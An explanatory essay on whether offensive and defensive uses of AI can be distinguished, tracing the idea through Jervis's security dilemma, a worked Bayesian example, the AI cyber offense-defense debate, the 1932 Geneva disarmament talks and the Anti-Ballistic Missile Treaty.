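# Telling offensive from defensive uses of AI, and why it matters for arms control

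## The proposal and the ideas behind it

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, suggests that research on artificial intelligence (AI) "could potentially improve the distinguishability of offensive and defensive uses" of the technology, or how easily an outside observer can tell one kind of use from the other. It says such research could also make AI systems in general easier to trace and interpret. The suggestion appears in a single parenthesis in an appendix on arms control (agreements between rival states to limit their weapons). The report lists fifty-nine authors from some thirty companies, universities and institutes, and most of it is about how AI developers can back up their claims about safety, fairness and privacy.

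The need to tell permitted from forbidden activity in arms control is older than AI. A state gives up a weapon more readily when it can see that its rivals have given it up too, and it can see this only if the two kinds of activity look different. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see software, which contains much of what makes a military AI system dangerous. It is still unclear whether research can change that. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, urged their colleagues to take a leading role in arms control research because they found no reliable enough way to check what a military AI system will do.

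### Agreements without an enforcer

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the most widely used definition of arms control in 1961, according to the blog post *Defining Arms Control* (2009) on Arms Control Wonk. They started from the interests that enemies share: avoiding a war that both would regret, reducing the cost and risks of their competition, and limiting the size of any war that breaks out. Arms control in this sense need not mean fewer arms, as Schelling conceded in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961).

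*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, offers a narrower definition that makes it easier to decide what counts. It defines arms control as any agreement by which states limit work on particular weapons, or on particular features and applications of them, at any stage from research to use in battle. Nonproliferation treaties try to keep the underlying technology from spreading, while bans, such as those on land mines and cluster munitions, forbid only the weapon itself. Other treaties cap numbers, as New START did for American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. Still others govern only what armies may do with a weapon in wartime. Brundage and colleagues thought a broad ban on AI was unlikely to succeed because the technology has so many applications, but they had some hope for prohibitions on specific military uses.

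Treaties lack the courts and police that enforce regulations inside a country. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that because no institution can make and enforce international law, a policy of cooperation that benefits a state when others cooperate may end in disaster when they do not. (The dilemma is that the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less secure.) If one party to a treaty cheats, the others have to respond themselves, with sanctions, weapons of their own or force. Sometimes they do very little. Brundage and colleagues point to Syria, where Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons against civilians and suffered few consequences.

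Agreements hold mostly through reciprocity. Each state keeps to the limit because it expects the others to answer a violation in kind. Before ratifying the 1925 protocol against poison gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each declared that it would no longer bind them if any one country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre also cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow studied conduct in war, so his finding applies only by analogy to peacetime limits on building weapons, but it suggests how easily reciprocal restraint can break down. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held back from bombing each other's cities. That restraint collapsed after German bombers strayed off course and hit central London in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in return,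 and Hitler then launched the Blitz.

Reciprocity also works only when violations are noticed, which explains the interest in verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. International inspectors can do the checking, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or each side can use its own intelligence services, as under several Cold War missile treaties. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions require no formal inspections, only openness about destroying stockpiles. If checking is hard, a state may assume that its rivals are cheating in secret and start cheating itself so as not to fall behind. But intrusive checks may expose military secrets unrelated to the agreement. For AI agreements, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that violators would have the resources of a state and be willing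 to spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

### Four conditions for success

Brundage and colleagues list four conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed:

- Clear lines separate prohibited weapons from permitted ones.
- The perceived horribleness of the weapon outweighs its military value.
- States can make sure that others are complying, through formal verification or in some other way.
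- The agreement needs only a few states in order to work.

The list draws on work by Rebecca Crootof, Sean Watts and Paul Scharre, who compared historical attempts to restrain weapons. Scharre was one of the fifty-nine authors, and later developed the same scheme with Megan Lamberth in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The later works therefore elaborate on the list more than they independently test it. All of them use the historian's method of reading cases and judging what mattered.

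Complete bans, which draw a clear line, have held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as the early twentieth-century rules for submarines and bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to very complex treaties, but only two parties had to agree, and the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet states have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable.

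Brundage and colleagues note that some of these conditions lie outside the AI community's control and others may not, but they don't specify which. Tracing and interpreting AI systems would clearly help states check compliance. Better ways to tell offensive from defensive uses would help too, and might let negotiators draw lines they otherwise couldn't. Researchers would find it much harder to change how a weapon's horror weighs against its military value. Careful testing might reduce some exaggerated hopes for military AI, which could make a small difference, but there will still be buyers for weapons that work.

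Ordinary AI research may well make arms control harder by increasing the number of states with a given capability. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. Such improvements put a capability within reach of more countries, even while the most advanced models remain too expensive for all but a few.

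The 2020 proposal mainly addresses two of the four conditions, clear lines and the ability to check compliance. CNAS notes that Watts and Crootof agree on the influence of a weapon's effectiveness, which is arguably the most important factor in whether arms control succeeds. Research can remove an obstacle to an agreement that states already want, but it has much less effect on whether they want one.

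### Three distinctions that come apart

The proposal also has a gap. The condition about clear lines concerns the distinction between prohibited and permitted weapons, while the research that Brundage and colleagues have in mind would separate offensive from defensive uses. These two distinctions are different, and both are easily confused with a third, between military and civilian uses.

Something is offensive if it helps a state attack others and defensive if it helps a state hold off an attack. Whether it is military or civilian depends on who uses it and for what, and a dual-use technology has applications of both kinds. Whether it is prohibited or permitted depends on the text of a specific agreement. This last distinction does not exist until states agree on a rule, and they can draw it wherever they like.

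Missile interceptors are military objects designed to stop incoming missiles. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) nonetheless barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory with interceptors, while allowing up to one hundred in a designated area. Any additional interceptor there was prohibited, even though it was identical to the permitted ones.

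A more recent case is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws anti-personnel mines whatever their purpose. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and its Ministry for Foreign Affairs gave the country's defense needs as the reason in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had completed their own withdrawals in December 2025, as Abramson (2026) reported in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, and Poland had also given notice. Nobody had complained that the ban was unclear. It clearly prohibited a weapon that these governments had come to want for their own protection.

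Civilian objects can also be offensive or defensive, and which they are can depend on who owns them. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it built a line to Seistan while Russia did nothing, but Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if it built one while Britain did nothing.

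The line between military and civilian uses also doesn't settle what an agreement allows. Police may use riot control agents on civilians, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bars soldiers from using them against enemy combatants. Among military lasers, states have banned those designed to blind people permanently but still allow "dazzlers" that blind them briefly.

For anyone building verification tools, a tool's usefulness depends on what the treaty limits. A method that could reliably sort software for attacking computer networks from software for defending them would be very useful to inspectors under a treaty that banned attack software, but close to useless under one that capped the size of every military AI system, because they would need a way to measure size. Negotiators can sometimes base a limit on something observers can see. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of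 missiles, including conventional ones, because outsiders could recognize a missile far more easily than they could find out whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

### What an AI model is, and why one model has many uses

AI makes all three distinctions harder to draw because of how developers build the leading systems. A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. The first layer takes in data such as text or images, each layer transforms the data and passes it on, and the last produces an output. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The weights hold what the model has learned, and a developer can store them in files and copy them.

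Developers set these numbers, called weights, through training rather than by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers start with pre-training. They show the model billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers.

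Running a trained model, called inference, generally takes far less computing power than training it. This matters for arms control because other states might hope to notice or restrict the very large number of chips needed to train a frontier model, but once trained, the model can leak or change hands and run on much more modest equipment. Meta tried to limit access to its language model LLaMA, but somebody posted it on the forum 4chan.

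The product people use is usually a system built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access, filters against harmful content and other parts to models such as GPT-5. Developers can also connect a model to tools and let it pursue a goal over many steps, in which case they call it an agent.

Pre-training teaches a model patterns from an enormous range of material rather than preparing it for any one of these products. The same model can summarize a contract, translate a letter or write a program, depending largely on what the user asks for. A model that writes working software can also help to write malicious software, and finding a flaw in a program takes much the same work whether the user then repairs it or exploits it. Whether a use is offensive or defensive, military or civilian, therefore depends largely on factors outside the model,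 such as the request, the connected tools and what people do with the output. Even a finished weapon may show no outward sign of the AI inside it. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon may look a lot like a "dumb" one of the same kind, and that a vehicle's sensors may be visible while the algorithm that uses them is not.

The other two properties in the 2020 proposal are traceability and interpretability. Traceability is the ability to establish from marks and records where an AI system came from, what it ran on and what it did. Those records could help show how someone has used a system. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, which might show what a system can do before anyone uses it.

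In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked traceable logs of how people had designed and operated them, and that researchers did not agree on what interpretability meant. Interpretability still fell short six years later, when Fujimoto and Benz judged that attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks did not yet yield evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can rely on physical measurements that trained experts on each side can repeat.

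## Why it matters whether defense can be told from attack

Brundage and colleagues took it for granted that arms control would benefit if states could tell offensive uses of AI from defensive ones. The reasoning behind that assumption comes largely from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In a 1978 article on the security dilemma, he asked why states that want only to keep what they have so often end up in arms races and wars, and what makes this less likely.

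### The security dilemma, step by step

Jervis borrows Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well, but only if everyone stays at their post. A hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. They would all rather have the stag, so their interests don't conflict, but any hunter who suspects that another might leave has good reason to leave first. Disarmament among peaceful states works the same way. Each state most wants everyone to disarm, and least wants to be disarmed while others are armed.

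States also face problems that the hunters don't. A government cannot bind its successors, so a peaceful neighbor may turn hostile under a new leader. And many of the things a state does to protect itself threaten others. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but the navy Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid coasts and cut off trade. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Grey's concern about the German fleet was reasonable, but the Germans knew that Britain could seize their colonies and their trade in any quarrel.

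How strongly such fears drive a state depends mostly on what it would lose if it held back and its rival did not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions because it was an island. Austria had strong powers on all sides and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' internal affairs, which made those neighbors less secure.

### Two variables and four situations

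According to Jervis, whether a gain in one state's security comes at another's expense depends on two variables. The first is the offense-defense balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is cheaper or more effective. The second is whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. These variables are distinct, because a state might know exactly which of its rival's weapons are for attack and still have no affordable way to stop them.

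The balance between offense and defense involves both money and timing. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of defenses, arms races tend to die down, because each response is smaller than the build-up that provoked it. Once the forces exist, if the side that strikes first has an advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted, since each fears that the other is about to attack.

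Combining the two variables gives four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Arms races are likely, and crises push both sides to strike first. Even peaceful states find agreements extremely hard to reach. | Arming still worries rivals, but it adds more to one side's security than it takes from the other's. Careful states can avoid a race and reach agreements. |
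| **Outsiders can tell offensive from defensive forces** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may pay. They can agree on limits if they watch each other closely. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and a state that does so reveals its plans. A ban on such forces would cost peaceful states little. |

Europe before 1914 came close to the top-left situation. Bismarck's short, decisive wars had persuaded most leaders that attack had a large advantage, and they saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend. Countries sharply raised their military budgets in response to one another. Once war seemed likely, each army believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis believed that if leaders had understood the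 weapons they already had, Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century would have been in the safest of the four situations.

Through most of history, defending has been easier than attacking, but the two have been hard to tell apart. The armies and mobile guns that back up a line of forts, for example, can also support an invasion.

### What a visible difference would allow

Jervis argues that being able to tell offensive forces from defensive ones matters more than which side, offense or defense, has the advantage. In his view, a defensive advantage only eases the security dilemma, while a clear difference between the two kinds of forces nearly eliminates it.

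The most direct benefit of being able to tell defense from attack is that states can arm without threatening each other. Russia built its railroads to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which would have made it harder to supply an invading army in either direction. Missile submarines are a nuclear example. Land-based missiles can destroy an enemy's land-based missiles, so each side has to track how many the other has. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and hunting the other side's submarines took different equipment. Each superpower could therefore build as many missile submarines as it liked without forcing the other to respond, provided both believed they needed only the ability to retaliate.

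A visible difference between offensive and defensive weapons also lets states signal peaceful aims. If certain weapons are useful mainly to a state that plans to attack, doing without them is evidence of good intentions, and peaceful states can recognize one another. Neville Chamberlain reasoned this way in January 1939, when he told Mussolini that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack and asked what it could want more arms for. But states also misread one another's intentions, partly because they underestimate how threatening they look themselves. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States refused to let Japan have 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers instead of 60, and a Japanese spokesman took this as a sign that the United States wanted to keep open the possibility of attack.

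Early warning is a related benefit. An aggressor has to build and deploy offensive forces before it can use them, so others can keep their own forces small until they see a build-up. This warning is useful only if the build-up takes a fair amount of time and can't be disguised. Jervis thought both conditions almost always held, but AI puts them in doubt. A model that writes ordinary software may be able to start writing attack software as soon as somebody asks.

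Finally, states could ban offensive arms and keep the rest. Franklin Roosevelt proposed this to the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933, arguing that if all nations gave up the weapons that make a successful attack possible, their defenses would become impregnable. The Washington naval agreements of 1922 had already come close to this in the Pacific. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. Japan could still have taken the Philippines but could not have gone farther, and an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense." Such treaties are rare, either because states are not always willing to guarantee each other's security or because they have trouble telling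 offensive weapons from defensive ones, as many delegates complained in the 1930s.

### How reliable an instrument has to be

The following example is this text's own, and its numbers are invented. A state must choose between restraint and arming. It believes with probability 0.7 that its rival is a security seeker, a state that arms only to be safe. Otherwise the rival is greedy, meaning that it would want to expand even if it were safe. The payoffs to the state are:

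| | Rival is a security seeker | Rival is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 4 | −10 |
| **Arming** | 2 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival is a security seeker, restraint is worth 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, or 14*p* − 10, and arming is worth 2*p*. Restraint is better only when *p* is above 10/12, or about 0.83. At 0.7, restraint is worth −0.2 and arming 1.4, so the state arms even though it thinks its rival is probably a security seeker.

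Now suppose that the state has an instrument that examines the rival's forces and labels them offensive or defensive. For simplicity, security seekers build only defensive forces and greedy states only offensive ones. If the instrument is right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the state's new belief after a defensive reading:

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95

This is well above 0.83, so the state can choose restraint. If the instrument is right only 60% of the time, the same reading lifts the state's belief only to 0.42 / 0.54, or about 0.78, so the state arms. The decision changes at an accuracy of about 68%. Improving an instrument from 65% to 75% would therefore change what this state does, but improving it from 55% to 65% would not.

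The instrument can stop being useful if a greedy rival learns to disguise its build-up. Suppose the rival produces a defensive reading half the time instead of a tenth of the time, while the instrument remains 90% accurate for security seekers. A defensive reading then raises the state's belief that its rival is a security seeker only to 0.63 / 0.78, or about 0.81, and the state goes back to arming. The instrument is no longer useful to the state once the disguise works more than 42% of the time. If the disguise always works, a defensive reading slightly lowers the belief, to about 0.68, because a greedy rival would always pass the test and a security seeker would sometimes fail. Tests on cooperative subjects therefore reveal little about how well an instrument would work on a state that is trying to fool it.

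A rival can also mislead with real defenses. In 1936, the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter German territory and would change their foreign policies. An instrument that correctly labeled those forts defensive would still have misled observers about Hitler's intentions.

### Rational states and greedy ones

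In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) accepted most of this theory but found a gap in it. Jervis had observed that states often can't infer each other's motives from their weapons and so tend to assume the worst. But a rational state shouldn't assume the worst for that reason. If the weapons reveal nothing about motives, the state's opinion of its rival should stay where it was, at 0.7 in the example above.

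A rival's arming can make a rational state more hostile only if it reveals something about the rival's motives. Glaser cites Andrew Kydd's work on how it can. A state that felt safe would have no defensive reason to arm. So if there is some chance that a rival feels safe, its decision to arm is some evidence of greed, and a security seeker that arms out of fear may look greedy to another security seeker. To escape the security dilemma entirely, a state would need its rival to know both that it seeks only security and that it doesn't fear the rival, because a frightened state might attack to make itself safer.

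Democracies may be especially prone to one version of this mistake. A democracy may believe that everyone can see it is peaceful, and so build up its forces without worrying about the effect on others. When a rival responds, the democracy concludes that the rival must be greedy, since the rival had nothing to fear. Jervis cites a 1949 Senate hearing at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical proverb about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

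Security seekers may also buy offensive weapons to help an ally, recover lost territory, or deter an aggressor with the threat of a counterattack. An offensive reading is therefore weaker evidence of aggressive intent. If four in ten security seekers in the example held offensive forces, such a reading from the 90% instrument would lower the state's belief that the other is a security seeker to about 0.52, rather than 0.21. A defensive reading would still raise it to about 0.93. Even a very good instrument would thus be better at identifying security seekers than aggressors.

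Some critics think the approach starts from the wrong problem, because greedy states, rather than peaceful ones that misread each other, cause most conflict. According to Glaser, Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that there is no security dilemma once a greedy state exists. In the 1930s, for example, British leaders had learned from the First World War to worry about provoking an insecure Germany, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis concedes that this policy, which would have suited a peaceful Germany, helped destroy Europe.

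Glaser replies that states don't know in advance which kind of rival they face, and that this uncertainty, together with the security dilemma, is enough to produce competition even if no state is greedy. A state can also be both greedy and insecure. Restraint toward such a state may still make sense, because reducing its fear could make up for the military strength given up. Unilateral concessions to a greedy state that is already secure are always a mistake. The distinction still matters for policy. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard policy toward a greedy state is to deter it, while an insecure state calls for a more complicated policy.

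This answers the claim that greed makes the dilemma disappear, but greed may still be common. If the state in the example initially put the probability that its rival was a security seeker at only 0.3, a defensive reading from the 90% instrument would raise it to about 0.79, and the state would still arm. Better instruments help most where states already partly trust each other. Elsewhere they may give warning of an attack, but they are unlikely to lead to restraint.

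### When attack is much cheaper than defense

A clear difference between offensive and defensive forces also helps less when attack has a large advantage. States may know exactly what a defensive force looks like but be unable to afford one that works. A state that wants only security may then buy offensive weapons, or even strike first, so having such weapons no longer reveals much about a state's aims.

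Misjudging a rival also does more harm. If the payoff for restraint toward a greedy rival fell from −10 to −50 in the example, restraint would make sense only if the believed probability that the rival is not greedy were above about 0.96. The 90% instrument raises that probability to about 0.95, so it would no longer justify restraint.

A large advantage for defense also has a drawback. According to Montgomery's *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006), it encourages all states to adopt defensive forces, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to stand out. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offense and defense differ and neither has the advantage. In Jervis's safest situation, then, states may learn little about one another. Montgomery illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop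 cuts and Gorbachev's arms policies, but these are few cases to support such a strict condition.

Historians and political scientists also disagree about how much the balance between offense and defense affects war. Glaser cites a 1995 paper by James Fearon, who argued that the frequency of war over long periods contradicts the theory's predictions.

### Which side AI favors

If AI makes attack easier, states could become more able to use force and more afraid that others will use it, making arms races and war more likely. If AI favors defense, it may be stabilizing. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) framed the question this way, using drone swarms and tools for finding software flaws as examples. Much of the research since has dealt with the second example, attacks on computer networks.

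The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need to find only one serious flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all. Repairs are slow, especially in places such as hospitals. Attackers can also run an unreliable AI tool repeatedly until it works, but defenders can't risk a tool that occasionally brings down the system it protects. In one kind of attack, somebody slips a new flaw, disguised as a repair, into a software project. The 2026 paper *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* cites research that put the cost of attacking this way at about a thousandth of the cost of defending, with automated defenses catching only around 62% of attempts. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think tank analysis prompted by one of Anthropic's most capable models, warns that defenders cannot keep up because attackers have stronger incentives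 to automate and face fewer barriers.

Defenders also have advantages. An attacker usually has to complete several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice the attack, as the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In the final of a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, the seven teams' AI systems together found 77% of the flaws the organizers planted in 54 million lines of code, and fixed 61%. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts openings for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term.

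Few studies directly compare AI attack and defense. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems at the same time. When defenders had to keep their systems running as well as secure, their success rate was not statistically significantly different from the attackers' rate of breaking in. This is evidence against a large, inevitable advantage for attackers, at least in that setting, but it doesn't show that the two sides are equal.

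Evidence from outside the laboratory is also ambiguous. In September 2026 Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. But Martin (2026) also reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This could mean that defenders are getting ahead or that attackers are slower to adopt the new tools.

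The more detailed studies don't conclude that AI favors either offense or defense overall. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists forty-four ways AI could affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) expects the advantage to vary from tool to tool, and argues that decisions about research and deployment can shape it. If so, AI researchers might be able to influence both the balance and how easily offensive uses can be told from defensive ones. They could also shift the balance toward offense, because work on defensive tools may speed up offensive ones.

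The answer may differ again outside computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that a single AI system can favor offense in one field and defense in another, although offensive uses are often easier to develop.

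Corsi and colleagues also use "offense" more broadly than Jervis did. They ask whether AI makes society as a whole less safe, and they count deepfakes in influence campaigns as offensive. For Jervis, offense had the advantage when it was easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. AI could make hacking and propaganda much easier without making territory any easier to take, so evidence about hacking and propaganda can't show which of Jervis's four situations rival states are in.

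## Whether anything is offensive or defensive in itself

In describing his four situations, Jervis assumed that outsiders can at least sometimes tell forces for attack from forces for defense. Many diplomats and scholars have doubted that there is any difference. A soldier can use the same rifle to invade a neighboring country or to stand guard at home, and the doubters think the same is true of nearly everything armies buy. In 1932, governments asked their own military experts to settle the matter.

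### The experts at Geneva

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. In April it endorsed "qualitative disarmament", which meant banning certain kinds of weapons instead of cutting every country's numbers. The League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932), a report by one of the conference's committees, reproduces the instructions given to expert commissions for land, sea and air. They were to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defense, or most threatening to civilians.

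The argument over land weapons was mostly about tanks. In *500.A15A4 Land Armaments/91*, a telegram sent to Washington that May, Gibson, the acting chairman of the American delegation, reported that the experts couldn't agree on how a tank differed from an armored car. An American colonel on the technical committee blamed politics. The countries defeated in the First World War wanted to abolish every weapon that the peace treaties denied them. France disliked any limit on mechanized warfare, Britain wanted to protect its lighter fighting vehicles and supply trucks, and Poland and Bulgaria feared losing a means of defense against the Soviet Union.

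Britain proposed to treat all armed and armored vehicles above 25 tons as specifically offensive. France replied that only tanks of about 70 tons could be used against permanent fortifications, so only those should count. This surprised Gibson, who had understood the French to hold almost the reverse view, that medium tanks were offensive and very heavy ones were defensive because they couldn't travel far. By July, Britain was advocating a ban on tanks above 20 tons and on mobile guns above 155 millimeters, according to the record of debates in the British Parliament (Hansard 1932). The British army's own medium tanks and six-inch howitzers fell below these limits.

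In early June the land experts admitted that they could not agree unanimously on whether any single land weapon was offensive, as the Auckland Star's *Land Armaments* (1932) reported. The air commission, by contrast, resolved that all air armaments could be used offensively to some extent, but added that this did not rule out their defensive uses. It had already voted down, by 22 to 7, a German motion to class all military aviation as offensive. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932), the German delegate pointed out that the Treaty of Versailles had abolished Germany's air force because of its aggressive nature. At sea, Britain and the United States wanted to get rid of submarines and keep battleships, while several countries with few battleships considered submarines defensive.

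Each proposal had an obvious beneficiary. The Versailles settlement, for example, had already taken away Germany's tanks, military aircraft and submarines. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* describes how the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, offered to keep the restrictions on his country's "offensive" weapons if all other countries accepted the same ones. France would have had to give up a great deal to match restrictions that Germany was already under.

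Even if their governments had not told them to fail, the experts of 1932 would have had trouble finding the weight at which a tank becomes a weapon of attack, because that depends on what the tank has to get past. Seventy tons might have been a sensible figure for an attack on France, which was building a line of concrete forts, but a much lighter tank could threaten a country without such forts. Defining a tank is possible. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did it with a minimum weight of 16.5 tonnes, a gun of at least 75 millimeters and a turret that could turn all the way round. Gibson's telegram supports the view that the governments were to blame, but his delegation wanted to abolish tanks, so he was not a neutral judge of those who opposed it.

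The committee on chemical and biological weapons, with members from fourteen states, did reach agreement, by avoiding the question of whether gas was inherently offensive. Most members thought it was specifically offensive, but others thought it might be equally useful to attackers and defenders. The committee saw no point in discussing this further, because everyone agreed that gas threatened civilians and meeting one criterion was enough. It also recommended banning incendiary projectiles, except those designed for use against aircraft and used only for that purpose. The same anti-aircraft shell could therefore be permitted or prohibited depending on its target.

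### Whether design or use decides

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat active in disarmament talks, remarked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis quotes this and largely agrees, conceding that no simple definition is possible and that in many cases nobody can reach a judgment.

Jack Levy, in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), found that scholars used "offensive advantage" to mean several things, including the ease of conquering territory, the features of particular weapons and the benefit of striking first, so a weapon could count as offensive in one sense but not in another. John Mearsheimer argued in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) that an attacker's strategy matters more than the type of weapons on either side. In May 1940, France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, but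 the Germans massed theirs and broke through at one point, while the French had spread many of theirs along the front to support infantry.

In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Keir Lieber tested the common rule of thumb that mobility favors attack and firepower favors defense. He compared it with the history of railways, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He found that neither the results of battles nor the decisions of leaders fitted it well before the nuclear age.

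Weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive partly because defenders have to attack too. In November 1942 the Soviet Union used massed tanks to surround the German army at Stalingrad, on Soviet soil. Aggressors also rely on defensive weapons. When Egypt sent its army across the Suez Canal in October 1973, anti-aircraft missiles on its own side kept the Israeli air force away from the crossing. A ban on offensive weapons would presumably have allowed those missiles.

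Jervis classifies a weapon by asking which side would want it if the other side didn't have it. Tanks were useful for defense in 1940, when French tanks, properly used, could have stopped the German attack. But France needed tanks only because Germany had them, while Germany would have needed them to break through even if France had none. By this test, the tank was an offensive weapon that defenders also had reason to buy. However, the test requires a judgment about a hypothetical war, and governments disagreed on such judgments in 1932.

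Sean Lynn-Jones made a related reply in *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995), arguing that the theory doesn't require anyone to classify each weapon as offensive or defensive. Almost any weapon helps both attackers and defenders, but it may help one of them more, and analysts can ask how a whole set of forces changes the prospects of each. A country with many fortifications, short-range aircraft and reservists who live near their posts is badly equipped for conquest, even if its soldiers carry the same rifles as everyone else.

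Mikhail Gorbachev used this kind of difference in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing troops and units equipped to cross rivers under fire. Such units matter much more to an army that plans to advance through Western Europe than to one that plans to stay where it is, and NATO governments could watch them leave.

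The critics are right about most single weapons, but a force as a whole can still be much better suited to attack than to defense. This argument is strongest when attackers need things that defenders can do without, and those things are bulky and slow to replace. River-crossing equipment meets both conditions, but software may meet neither.

### A shield that makes attack safer

Missile defense is a harder case, because the weapon is defensive in the ordinary sense. It destroys incoming warheads and can do little else. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told reporters in London that a system meant to save lives could not cause an arms race. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such systems.

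The reasoning behind the treaty starts from the fact that neither superpower could stop a large nuclear attack, so each relied on the other's fear of retaliation for protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals have 1,000 warheads each and one builds a shield that can stop 200. If the other attacks first with its whole arsenal, 800 warheads get through and the shield makes little difference. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 850 of its rival's warheads on the ground, the shield can stop all 150 that are left for retaliation.

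A missile defense too weak to stop a full attack may still be able to stop the weaker retaliation that would follow if its owner struck first. Even if the rival doesn't believe its opponent is planning a first strike, the possibility gives it a reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fire early.

The treaty dealt with this by regulating numbers and places. Early-warning radars were a particular problem, because a large radar that detects an attack may also be able to guide interceptors. Each side agreed to build new ones only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar there can give warning, but it is exposed and badly placed for managing a defense of the interior. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of miles from the nearest border. Its location and the direction it faced were enough to show a violation, whatever its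 purpose, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

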